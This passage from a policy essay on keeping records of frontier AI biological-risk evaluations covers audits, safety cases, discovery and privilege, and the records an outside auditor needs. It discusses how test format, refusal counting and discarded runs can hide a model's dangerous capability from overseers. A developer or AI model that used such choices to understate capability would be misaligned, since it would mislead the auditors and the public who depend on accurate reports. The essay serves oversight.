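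The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is thin. NTIA asserts the effect without measuring it, and NIST says only that a named contact will "potentially" lead people to think more about quality. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that documentation does not reduce risk directly, and it lists as an unsolved problem how to design documentation that reliably reduces risk instead of merely increasing transparency. This is compatible with an indirect benefit, as when someone writing a memo spots a faulty test and has it rerun, but it suggests that companies can't count on that benefit.

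This argument depends on someone writing the record before the decision and giving the real reasons. A memo that a lawyer writes a week after release can't have influenced the decision to release. Even when record-keeping works perfectly, it contributes to transparency only by giving the company a reason it can disclose, where otherwise it might have had only a shared feeling that the model was fine.

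### Something to compare a statement with

Suppose a company's system card reports that testers found the model gave novices no meaningful help, and a novice later uses the model to make a toxin. This wouldn't show that the statement was misleading, because the testers may have looked hard and found nothing. To enforce the new state bans on misleading statements, an attorney general would need evidence of what the company had seen when it published the card.

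A former employee could supply this information from memory. Bommasani and colleagues favour clear legal protection for whistleblowers, partly for this reason. But a company can dispute one person's recollection of a meeting more easily than its own test log.

Supporters of record-keeping cite tobacco as their main precedent. Independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and the manufacturers' own research confirmed the harm, but in 1954 the manufacturers paid for public statements stressing that the evidence was uncertain. Litigation eventually revealed the internal evidence. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, and the settlement required payments estimated at between $200 billion and $240 billion over the first 25 years.

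In the tobacco case, outsiders obtained truthful records, understood them and acted on them, so it is evidence of actual transparency and not just the possibility of it. But 44 years passed between the public statements and the settlement, and a great many people smoked during that time. The final links, access and action, mattered most, and they depended on courts that could force companies to hand over documents.

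Bommasani and colleagues say that they do not attribute the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers. We also can't use famous examples to estimate how often records expose a false statement, because a company that destroyed its incriminating files in time would probably never become a case study. If anything, these missing examples strengthen the case for requiring companies to keep their files.

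### Checking what nobody can publish

A company that keeps records can show them to a few people whom both it and the public have reason to trust, rather than publishing dangerous biological details or giving the public an assurance without evidence. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be appropriate to be transparent towards a "carefully scoped set of actors", such as a government agency or a certified auditor. They also say that a company can disclose commercial secrets to a government at little risk, as long as the government keeps them secure.

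A trusted expert who has the transcripts can look for runs that failed for technical reasons and check whether the published summary is fair, without anyone publishing a working protocol for making a pathogen.

Keeping records makes a developer much more transparent to an auditor who can read them. The public gains much less, because it has to decide how far to believe the auditor. Bommasani and colleagues propose disclosing facts that would help it decide, such as how much time and access an outside evaluator had, whether the developer paid, and what the evaluator was not free to say. They also think policy should often favour publication over confidential access, because journalists, academics and members of the public are often the first to notice harm.

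The argument holds only if suitable readers exist and can afford the work. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, after an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, used about $400,000 worth of credits for running an OpenAI model, and that OpenAI supplied the credits for free. SB 813, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2026, would have the state certify independent verifiers by January 2028. This might help with trust, though not with funding.

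### Trust but verify

An approach to AI policy that its supporters call "trust but verify" combines several of these arguments. Bommasani and colleagues first set it out in their California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, develops the approach as a guide to implementing SB 53, the state's frontier AI law.

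AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may fix the wrong rules in place, while one that waits for good evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so under this approach the government trusts them to design their own ways of managing risk but requires them to disclose the evidence behind these practices. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. Over time, the evidence should also help legislators write better rules.

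Bommasani and colleagues add that disclosure needn't cost much, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. They also expect competition to help, since a company with poor safety practices would stand out if customers and investors could see verified information about them. Voluntary disclosure was still limited when they wrote. They cite a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they did to reduce those risks.

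The bargain has attracted people who went on to work on both sides of it, in industry and government. Since co-writing the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic and Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services.

A public body can verify a claim about a past assessment only if the evidence still exists and the body can get access to it. SB 53 states no right of inspection, and its retention rule covers only redacted passages, so it does more for trust than for verification. The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a first step and urges California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

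### Necessary but not sufficient

Careful supporters say that transparency requires records, but that records alone won't produce it. Cobbe and colleagues end their case for reviewability by listing its limits. Records may miss the business model behind a system or the balance of power around it. In the biological weapons case, the files might document every test but omit that a rival was about to release a better model. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that even useful transparency "will only go so far without substantive accountability and control mechanisms".

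Keeping records does not create transparency if outsiders never see them. Even if outsiders see everything, they may be unable to change anything, which leaves transparency without accountability. When Bommasani and colleagues call transparency "necessary but insufficient", they are mostly referring to this second problem and to companies' ability to obscure evidence that is already public, as the tobacco industry did.

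Good records don't show whether a decision was right, either. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) examines how technical standards define traceability. Under one definition, it is the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". The paper objects that tracing a reason doesn't establish whether it is a good one. An outsider might follow a complete trail from the system card to the memo and find that the memo's argument is weak. Someone with the standing to be heard still has to point out the weakness.

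The claim that records are necessary also needs qualifying, because outsiders can learn some things without them. SecureBio needed none of OpenAI's files to show what o3 could do. But to find out whether a company moved its threshold after seeing the score, an outsider needs either the memo recording that decision or someone who was at the meeting, remembers it accurately and is willing to talk.

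## The case that keeping records adds paperwork or discourages candour

Suppose the memo exists and the outsider in the biological weapons case reads it. Critics worry that she will learn nothing from it, because the company recorded what was easy to record instead of what mattered. They also worry that its author expected a reader like her and so wrote a more guarded memo. These worries are slightly at odds, since a file that tells outsiders nothing can't do a company much harm. But a company can have both problems at once if it keeps a large archive of harmless forms and nobody writes down the few conversations that mattered.

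### Who decides what goes in the file

The organisation usually decides what a record will contain long before anyone asks to see it. In the biological weapons case, the staff chose the tests, the threshold, the meetings that needed minutes and the form on which testers enter their results. If the form has a box for the score but none for problems, a tester who notices that a wrong setting made the model refuse a third of the questions may well enter only the score. She hasn't lied, but an auditor who checks the form for empty boxes won't discover the problem.

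Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, became a leading critic of this kind of checking in the 1990s, when Britain was extending audits from company accounts to places like hospitals and universities. An auditor can't redo a surgeon's work, so she checks the hospital's quality controls, mostly written procedures and sign-offs. The hospital learns what she looks for and produces more of it. Power described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable", a phrase Verma and colleagues quote. A clean report then shows that the hospital has a control system, but patients may take it to mean that the surgery is good.

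An auditor with no training in biology could confirm that the right committee approved a model evaluation's threshold on the right date. But she could easily miss the kind of problem SecureBio found with OpenAI's o3, where an easier answer format had hidden a real improvement.

More expert auditors would help, but they wouldn't remove every difficulty. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) dispute the assumption that anyone who can see into a system can understand and govern it. They list ten limits of transparency. One is volume, as when an organisation that has to share its records prints all of them and leaves investigators to search hundreds of reams of paper. Another is technical. When Google's photo app labelled black people as gorillas, engineers with full access to the system couldn't say precisely where the fault lay. A third is that a disclosure captures one moment,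 while the system keeps changing.

Whether an outsider needs to understand what happened inside the neural network depends on what they want to know. A biologist can judge whether a model gave useful advice on virology by reading the transcript. A more serious problem for AI risk assessments seems to be that developers adjust models and safeguards after release, so even a perfect record of tests in March may describe a product that is no longer available by September.

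### Compliance in form

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that a law can come to mean whatever the companies under it already do. She called this "legal endogeneity" and based the idea on how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act's ban on workplace discrimination. Where the law is vague about what an employer must do, lawyers and personnel staff fill in the details. They tend to focus on efficiency and the risk of lawsuits, and they create training sessions, checklists and diversity offices that have little power. As these become common, judges start to treat them as evidence that an employer obeyed the law, even where discrimination continues.

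In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) argues that the same thing is happening to privacy law. He interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives at firms that sell compliance software, and attended product demonstrations and webinars. He found that compliance staff had wide freedom to interpret vague privacy rules, and that clear rules were often so procedural that software could generate a paper trail in place of actual compliance. In an interview with the legal scholar Daniel Solove, Waldman includes record-keeping among the duties in European privacy law that technology companies turn into "check-box compliance".

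The American frontier AI laws leave plenty of room for this. They require a large developer to follow a framework it wrote itself, and in Illinois an auditor will check whether it did. If the developer promises in its framework that a safety committee will "review" every biological evaluation, it can arguably keep that promise with a two-minute agenda item. If most developers do the same, a judge might later accept the two-minute review as normal industry practice, which would complete the process Edelman described. The laws are too new for anyone to know whether courts will accept such reviews.

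One difficulty with the theory is that empty procedures are hard to tell from real ones. A company that takes privacy seriously also has training and paper trails, and Waldman accepts that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers. Showing that a procedure is only symbolic requires a measure of privacy or safety that doesn't come from the paperwork. Interviews and product demonstrations are good evidence of how compliance can become empty, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

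### An aircraft that was safe on paper

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The crash is evidence about the aircraft's safety that didn't come from its paperwork. Fuel had reached a hot pipe, most likely after an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). It had no statutory powers and sat on Ministry of Defence premises, but Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thinks its conclusions and its naming of individuals leave no doubt about its independence.

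Regulations introduced in 2002 required military aircraft to have a safety case, a document that identifies potentially catastrophic hazards and sets out how to deal with them before they cause an accident. BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of its safety case between 2001 and 2005, a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Many people want roughly this arrangement for frontier models, with the developer doing most of the assessment and both a public body and an independent party checking it.

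*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a training company's reprint of the review's executive summary, describes how the people involved treated the safety case as a tick-box exercise because they widely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway". BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team failed to read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable".

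In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) says that the Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew that it existed. He also lists a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. For example, the writers gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, and set out to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. Auditors tended to examine the process and not the substance, which is almost exactly Power's complaint.

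Haddon-Cave traces the Nimrod fire to design flaws dating back to 1969 rather than to the paperwork, and he also blames years of budget cuts and reorganisation. But he concludes that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. He also thinks safety cases had become dangerous in themselves, because thick, glossy documents gave people a false sense of security. A developer's staff could come to rely on a long system card in the same way.

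Supporters of record-keeping can use the Nimrod case too. Haddon-Cave faults the ministry's team for not reading BAE's reports carefully, which suggests that a careful reader could have seen how much was unfinished. The safety case failed to protect the crew, but years after the handover its records helped Haddon-Cave, an outsider, find out why, including which hazards BAE had left open and who had signed without reading.

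### Better criteria and better readers

Supporters reply that weak criteria and absent readers caused the problems in all these cases, and that better rules can address both. The critics partly agree. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable". He recommended making them shorter, renaming them "risk cases" so that their writers stop assuming the aircraft is safe, and giving the people who operate and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. In a statement on the *Nimrod Review* (December 2009), he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

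Power wrote in The Independent in 1994 that audits are needed, "often very demanding ones", because both business and the public sector tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside checks. But he objected that Britain had extended a narrow kind of audit too far and let it displace other forms of accountability.

Stronger criteria for AI records would specify the important contents to include. A rule could require a developer to keep failed test runs and the thresholds it considered and rejected. It could also require the auditor to regrade a sample of transcripts instead of checking signatures. But someone capable still has to read the records. *Transparent to whom*, a 2018 paper on algorithmic accountability, concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. For biological risk, that audience is people who understand both virology and model testing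 and don't work for a developer, and there are probably few of them.

Developers could store every transcript and still keep their risk cases "document-lite", as Haddon-Cave wanted. In his earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Lord Cullen wrote that a safety case needn't contain the detail of every individual assessment, as long as it identifies the methods used and where to find the details. A frontier developer could likewise write ten pages that a busy official will read and keep the transcripts separately, in an order that lets the official find the right one.

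The Ladbroke Grove inquiry also gives a reason to doubt the reply. Haddon-Cave points out that Cullen had found railway safety cases bureaucratic, companies too reliant on consultants to write them, and the audits inadequate. A former railway inspector told Cullen that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen reported in 2001, but the Nimrod safety case, which another industry began work on that year, had the same faults.

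Record-keeping may add paperwork partly because it trains people to keep more records. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, asks why auditing keeps expanding despite criticism from academics and practitioners. He argues that maintaining an audit trail shapes people's habits, so that they go on producing auditable accounts. He adds that this can create value as well as destroy it. In AI risk assessment, a tester could pick up the useful habit of logging failed runs or the wasteful one of filling in every box.

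Better criteria would also need interpreting. If a law required auditors to regrade "a representative sample" of transcripts, compliance staff would help decide what "representative" meant, and the process Edelman described could start again. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces or the regulator to write safety cases instead of the manufacturer. AI laws mostly leave the assessment with the developer, perhaps because few people elsewhere could do it. The faults can be fixed, as supporters say, but the history gives less reason to expect that they will be.

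### Writing for a reader

Critics also argue that a duty to keep records changes what people are willing to write, even if the criteria are perfect and the reader is an expert.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that people who must disclose their reasons will invent presentable ones. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks the result can be worse when experts are unable or unwilling to deceive, because they may then limit themselves to reasons that a non-expert can follow, and so make less use of the expertise they were hired for.

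Suppose a virologist reads the model's answers and feels uneasy. Each contains the kind of small mistake a good graduate student would make, and she suspects that a novice could correct it with some persistence. She can't quantify this suspicion. If she expects an auditor to ask for the basis of every judgement, she might leave her unease out of the memo, which would make the memo misleading. Or she might learn to ignore such feelings and rely on the score, which would keep the memo honest but make the assessment worse.

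This directly conflicts with the argument that writing down reasons improves decisions, though both effects could be real. Having to record reasons may expose one person's poor reason and lead another person to give up a good one that is hard to put into words. A company could reduce the loss of good reasons by asking its experts to record their hunches as hunches, but the experts would have to trust that nobody would later use a wrong hunch against them.

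### Discovery and privilege

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. Under the federal rules, a party can ask for anything relevant to a claim or defence, if the request is proportionate to the case and the material is not privileged. This covers emails, chat messages, drafts and test logs, whether or not their authors expected them to be kept.

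Suppose someone uses the model in an attack and the victims' families sue the company. During testing, a biologist had messaged a colleague, "this is better than my old supervisor". She was referring to one answer out of 400, and the rest were useless. The families' lawyer will show the jury her message. The company can show them the other 399 answers, but it would much rather she had never written the message.

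Lawyers advise clients to write less. They tell staff to stick to facts, avoid speculating about blame and discuss sensitive matters by phone. They may also recommend deleting chat messages after a few weeks. Deletion is generally lawful unless another rule requires the company to keep the messages. But once a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, it must preserve whatever is relevant, and courts can punish it for failing to.

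A company can also route the work through its lawyers. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared because of an expected lawsuit. If the company's lawyer commissions a review of the biological tests to advise on liability, the families may never see the memo. But the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege covers communications, not the underlying facts, so the families could still question the biologist under oath about the answers she got from the model. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary email also does not make it privileged.

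Most American courts hold that a company that voluntarily shows a privileged communication to one outsider loses the privilege against everyone else. A company that would otherwise let an auditor read its lawyer's memo about the tests might therefore refuse, because a future plaintiff could then demand a copy. An auditor can expect to see less of an assessment when the company runs more of it through its lawyers.

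Discovery in a lawsuit can expose a company's internal records, as it did in the tobacco litigation. Critics count this as a drawback of keeping records, and it is one for the company, but the same exposure appeals to people who want transparency. A company may also need its records to show good faith, so even a lawyer concerned only with the company's interests shouldn't always advise against keeping them. Evidence of what companies delete and what they label as privileged is a better guide than legal theory to which consideration prevails in practice.

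### Work that changes to suit its records

Lawyers affect what staff write about their work, but a record-keeping duty can also change the work itself. Chappidi and colleagues call this second effect "accountability capture". They adapt an idea from Philip Agre, who observed in the 1990s that before computers can track an activity, somebody has to reorganise it to make it trackable. He divided this process into five steps. Suppose, for example, that a developer wants records of the sessions in which biologists try to extract useful advice from a model.

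1. **Analysis.** Someone studies the sessions and breaks them into units that a database can hold, such as a prompt, a response and a rating from one to five.
2. **Articulation.** She sets rules for combining the units. A session, for instance, consists of at least 20 prompts, each with a rating.
3. **Imposition.** Managers tell the biologists to work this way.
4. **Instrumentation.** Software collects the entries, and the biologists start to work with the software in mind.
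5. **Elaboration.** Managers and auditors analyse the entries, combine them with other records and adjust the rules.

Record-keeping can give a biologist who would have spent the whole afternoon on one promising line of attack a reason to type 20 short prompts instead. This makes the test worse at finding what the model can do, but an auditor who sees only the database can't tell, because it is complete and every entry is true.

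People also change their behaviour to evade rules. Chappidi and colleagues discuss employers who track office attendance by counting how often staff tap their cards at the door. Some employees began "coffee badging", which means tapping in, having a coffee and leaving, so Amazon set a minimum visit of two hours. Rules for AI testing could develop in the same way, with each new requirement added to stop the latest workaround.

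Test records show who ran each session and how long it took, so an employer can use them to judge a tester's performance. A tester who knows this may hesitate to log her own mistakes, which are among the things an auditor most needs to see.

Accountability capture can include changes for the better. If a rule requires staff to log failed runs and they start paying attention to those runs, that is also accountability capture, and it is what the rule was meant to achieve. Chappidi and colleagues make this point themselves, and the practitioners they surveyed reported improvements as well as evasion. The objection is therefore stronger against particular rules, like a minimum of 20 prompts, than against keeping records at all.

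### Files that are dangerous to keep

Some records, however honest, would cause harm if they leaked. The clearest case is transcripts in which testers got a model to help with a pathogen. Auditors need these more than any other records, but they would also be the most useful to a thief who wanted to make a weapon. Testers often work with versions of a model that have had their safeguards removed, so the transcripts may contain answers that a thief could not get from the public version. The danger lasts as long as the file is kept, which is a reason to think carefully before extending retention periods.

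A full record of an evaluation can also reveal trade secrets, such as how a model works or which prompts bring out its best performance. One practitioner told Chappidi and colleagues that a leak "could help our competitors and our clients competitors", and another worried about what the company's own cloud provider might do with the records. Chappidi and colleagues find these fears understandable but think that public policy may override them. Companies can also invoke trade secrets to hide something embarrassing, and outsiders can't easily tell when they are doing so.

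A legal duty to keep records can conflict with the legal duty to protect personal data. Logs of how people use a model can include their medical questions or plans to leave a job. Data protection law in many countries requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, use it only for specified purposes and delete it when those purposes end. An organisation that keeps everything in case an auditor asks for it may break all of these rules.

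Deleting records can hurt the people it was meant to protect. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of a British police force that used facial recognition on crowds and deleted the images of everyone the software did not match to a watchlist. This protected the privacy of passers-by, but it also made it harder to check whether the software worked less well for some groups than others, because the images needed for the comparison no longer existed.

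### What protection would cost

People who want both candour and records have suggested several ways to get them, and each gives something up.

One way to keep self-assessments candid is to protect them by law. Under a 2005 statute, American hospitals can send analyses of their own mistakes to patient safety organisations, and patients who sue generally can't obtain those analyses, though they can still get the original medical records. Lenders have a narrower protection. A lender that tests itself for discrimination, for instance by sending in pretend applicants, can keep the results from both regulators and plaintiffs, as long as it acts on any likely violation it finds. A similar rule for AI might let a biologist testing a model write down exactly what she thought of its answers.

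A broad privilege of this kind hurts the people with the best reason to see the record. The families in the invented lawsuit couldn't use the biologist's assessment, however damning it was, and a similar privilege might have kept the tobacco companies' research out of court. Lawmakers can limit the harm by protecting opinions but not test results, or by withdrawing the protection from a company that finds a problem and ignores it. But if an AI law copied the lenders' protection, which covers only voluntary tests, lawmakers would have to choose between requiring an assessment and protecting it.

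Supervised reading addresses the risk of leaks. An outsider reads the records on the company's machine and takes no copies away, much as the Illinois audit law allows. Lawyers in patent disputes often inspect source code this way. But the reader can't use her own tools or consult a colleague, and the arrangement leaves little for anyone to check later. It also does little for candour, because the biologist still knows that somebody will read what she wrote, and it doesn't stop a court from ordering the company to produce the file.

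Tiered access extends redaction by giving different readers different versions of the record. A government specialist might see every transcript, an auditor most of them, academic researchers a sample with the dangerous steps removed, and the public a summary. As with redaction, everyone below the top tier has to trust someone who has seen more. Whoever sorts the records also has a good deal of power, because they can put a botched test in the same restricted tier as a recipe for a toxin. If the developer does the sorting, someone independent with access to the top tier needs to check it.

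### Where the two sides part

Much of this dispute is about facts, and one could imagine evidence that would settle a good part of it.

Supporters of record-keeping think rules can specify what a competent outsider needs to check an assessment. Critics expect the file to leave out something decisive, either because it was said in a conversation or because nobody realised they were making a choice. An expert who wasn't involved in an old assessment could test this by using its archive to try to regrade the tests, reconstruct the decision and find errors that the company already knows about.

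To find out whether these records are truthful, researchers would have to compare what staff wrote with sources not produced for an auditor, such as automatic logs or confidential interviews. Critics predict that the two will differ most where lawsuits or penalties are likely. Supporters predict that people will write more honestly when they know someone can cross-check their records. Both could be right about different companies, or about different kinds of record within the same company.

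Even when a record is sufficient and truthful, outsiders can leave it unread, or read it without anything changing as a result. Ananny and Crawford note that disclosure shames only those who are vulnerable to shame, and that the data broker industry has so far withstood calls for transparency. Relevant evidence would include how often outsiders request and receive records, whether recipients have the skill and time to read them, and what companies change afterwards.

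## Which records an outside auditor needs

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1215* requires audit documentation to allow "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the team did, when and how thoroughly, what evidence it found and what it concluded. The documentation must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. PCAOB borrowed the idea from the federal government's audit office, and the core wording has not changed since the Federal Register (2004) published it.

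The rule covers financial auditors' own working papers, not the company's books, so it needs some adapting for AI risk assessments. There, the developer's staff usually run the tests and draw the conclusion, so an outsider would have to be able to follow their records. The outsider also has more reason to check those records, because the developer's staff are less independent than a financial auditor.

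An experienced auditor, in PCAOB's sense, understands audits and has studied the company's industry. For the biological weapons case, that would be someone who knows both virology and model testing. A file can pass even if a journalist couldn't understand it. The auditor needs to see how the team reached its conclusion, but doesn't have to agree with it. PCAOB doesn't set a length, but it expects more documentation where the risk is higher and where the work took more judgement, and an AI risk assessment takes a great deal of judgement. If a gap is found later, the team can't fill it with an oral explanation alone, though one may clarify written evidence.

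### Before the test

The earliest record an outside auditor needs in the file on the biological weapons case sets out the scope: which harms the company considered, who might cause them, and what help they would need from the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the reporting standard that Reed and colleagues used as their checklist, gives an example of the detail required. In its scenario, a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous pathogen, and laboratory technique is a major barrier. A test of textbook knowledge would reveal little about that scenario, however well the staff ran it. Without a record of the scope, the auditor can't tell whether the company tested for the right danger, or whether it considered another and decided not to test for it.

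The auditor also needs the threshold, the reasons for it and some proof of when the company set it. Without this record, outsiders can't tell whether the company set the threshold before or after it saw the score. A date on a memo is weak proof because anyone can add one later. Giving the threshold to an outsider before testing begins is much stronger proof. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report whether they set their score ranges before the test, and whether they registered them publicly or with a credible third party. A developer may still change the threshold afterwards, as long as it discloses the change.

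The reasons for a threshold often depend on how well people do on the same questions as the model. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The file should therefore include who the experts were, how long they had and what they could look up. If they were rushed or had no internet access, their scores will understate what experts can do, and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

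The threshold memo should also give the scoring rules, such as whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer and whether to use the model's average over five attempts or its best one. These rules can determine which side of the threshold a model falls on, so the auditor has as much reason to ask when the company chose them as when it chose the threshold.

### What the company tested, and how hard

Developers often test several versions of a model in the weeks before release. If the file doesn't identify the exact version, the auditor can't tell whether the assessment applies to the product people are using. An earlier version may be noticeably less capable than the released one. McCaslin and colleagues ask a developer that tested only such a version to estimate the difference.

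The auditor also needs to know which safeguards were switched on during each test. A test with safeguards gives some idea of what an ordinary user would get, while a test without them is closer to what a determined attacker could get by finding a way round them. The score without safeguards is not always higher. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that did better with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because removing safeguards also damages a model's abilities. A careful company would run both versions and keep both results.

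A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try very hard. To tell which, the auditor needs the test questions, the prompts, the tools the model could use, the limits on its time and output, and the hours that staff spent trying to improve its performance. McCaslin and colleagues cite research that found that a single technique, such as giving a model tools or having it reason step by step, can raise its score about as much as making the model significantly larger. Without these records, the auditor can't tell whether someone more persistent would have got more out of the model, which is the most important question about a dangerous ability.

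An auditor also needs a record of the question format. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version of SecureBio's virology test and 44% on the harder one, so a file with only the scores would make it look as if the model had got worse.

An auditor needs the exact text the model received as well as the published test, because testers usually reword questions, add instructions or attach documents before giving them to a model. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes a data format that stores the original question separately from the text the model received. An auditor could then see whether a stray instruction such as "answer briefly" had lowered the model's score.

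### Transcripts, scoring and failed runs

To check whether a score is right, an auditor needs both the transcripts, which show what the model answered, and the scoring code, which shows how those answers became a number. If she has only the transcripts, she can regrade the answers herself, but she may not be able to explain why her total differs from the reported one. She can't use the scoring code without the transcripts because she would have no answers to run it on.

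Grading can go wrong when an answer key is so rigid that it rejects a correct quantity given in different units. Many companies use another AI model as the grader, and McCaslin and colleagues cite a finding that such graders can recognise answers from models of their own family and score them more generously. Where people do the grading, the file should include each grader's marks as well as the average. If two graders think an answer is useless but the third, the only one who has worked with the virus in question, thinks it would succeed, the average makes the answer look mediocre.

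The auditor also needs records of runs that failed or that the team discarded, with the reason for discarding each one. Without them, the auditor can't tell whether the published score was the test's only result. Suppose three runs score 46%, 52% and 53%, and the team discards the last two because of a software fault. The fault may be real, but the auditor needs the logs of all three runs to check whether the run that scored 46% had the same fault.

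A company testing a model for dangerous abilities is tempted to publish its lowest score. An auditor used to ordinary benchmarks, where companies are tempted to publish the highest, might look for the wrong kind of selection. The PCAOB requires financial auditors to keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusion, along with a record of what they did about it, and this rule applies easily to AI risk assessments.

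### A score of 46%

Suppose a system card reports that a model answered 46% of 200 virology questions correctly and concludes that the model is below the 50% threshold.

Even without the company's files, a reader can work out that this conclusion is shaky. If the 200 questions are a random sample of all the questions the testers might have asked, the 95% interval around the score is

0.46 ± 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200),

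or about 39% to 53%. The threshold lies within it, so the result is compatible with an ability somewhat above 50%. The test would have needed roughly 600 questions for a score of 46% to exclude the threshold.

Suppose the auditor gets the transcripts. Of the model's 200 responses, 92 are right, 88 are wrong, and 20 are refusals, in which the model declined to help because the question looked dangerous. If she leaves out the refusals, the score is 92 out of 180, or 51%, which is above the threshold. Whether the model scores below the threshold therefore depends on how the company counted refusals. She still hasn't shown that the model is dangerous, because the new interval, about 44% to 58%, also contains 50%.

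Whether a refusal should count as a wrong answer depends on what the threshold covers. If it covers what the public can get from the released model, the company was right to mark refusals as wrong, because a refusal does not help the user. If it covers what the model is able to do, a refusal does not show that the model lacks the ability, since an attacker may find a way around it.

Anyone who leaves out the refusals also assumes that the model would have done as well on those 20 questions as on the other 180. The questions that sound most dangerous may also be the hardest, in which case 51% overstates the model's ability.

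It also isn't always obvious whether a response is a refusal. A model may decline to give a protocol but describe the general approach, or give a vague answer that could reflect either caution or ignorance. If the auditor decides that four of the 20 were failed attempts, the score is 92 out of 184, or 50%. If she decides that five were, it drops to 49.7%, so the company's conclusion could depend on how someone interprets a single response.

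A score of 46% on 200 questions means the model got 92 right, but the other 108 could be any mixture of errors, refusals and crashes. A system card that also reported the 20 refusals would be an improvement, because a reader could then calculate that the model got 51% of the questions it didn't refuse right. She would still need item-level records to check which questions the model refused, how hard they were, and whether she agrees that all 20 responses were refusals. These records contain each question, the conditions under which the model received it, the model's answer and the mark.

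Every test run produces these records, but testers routinely discard them once they have the total score, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. To show that keeping them is practical, the paper presents an archive of more than 10.7 million model responses to over 160,000 questions from widely used tests, all in one format. The archive suggests that volume and formatting are weak reasons for discarding records, though it doesn't solve the problem of storing dangerous transcripts safely.

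The paper recommends that testers publish this material. One objection is that developers could then train future models on the questions, deliberately or not, which would spoil the test. That risk is a good reason to keep a private set of virology questions unpublished, but it doesn't justify deleting the answers, which an auditor can read without publishing.

### From the score to the decision

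The file also has to record how people interpreted the score. The auditor needs the experts' written judgements, including any dissent, to find out whether someone who understood the evidence thought the conclusion was wrong. Under the PCAOB's standard, a financial auditor who disagrees with the team's final conclusion should document the disagreement, and the file must also give the team's basis for resolving it. A virologist who felt uneasy about the model's answers could likewise record her concerns in a paragraph. Ideally, the experts would write down their views before they meet, since people often soften an opinion once they know the boss disagrees.

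The record of the decision should include who made it, when, what they had read, and what would make them reverse it. Without this, the auditor can't tell who accepted the risk, on what grounds, or whether they had read the technical report. McCaslin and colleagues also ask how long the safety team had to consider the results, because some companies have allowed only hours or days before a release. Careful thought is unlikely in an afternoon, though even two weeks doesn't guarantee it.

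An auditor also needs to know which alternatives the developer considered. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend recording how a developer considered its safeguards, which options it looked at, and why it chose as it did. An auditor may well find it reasonable that a company rejected a stronger filter because it also blocked legitimate medical questions, but she may not if the only recorded reason is the launch date.

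A company could lay out its release memo like the completion document that the PCAOB requires at the end of each audit. That document identifies every significant finding and either explains it or refers to the supporting documents that do. With such a memo, an auditor would not have to read 10,000 transcripts to find the 20 that staff had argued about.

The last records cover monitoring after release, including what the company watched for, what it found, and what it changed. Without them, the auditor can judge whether the release decision was reasonable when it was made, but not whether the company should have revisited it. For example, the company might have tested the model without web access and added a search tool three months later. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A developer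 could do the same with its own assessments by writing in the release memo that the conclusion applies only while the model has no web access.

### What the reporting standards ask for

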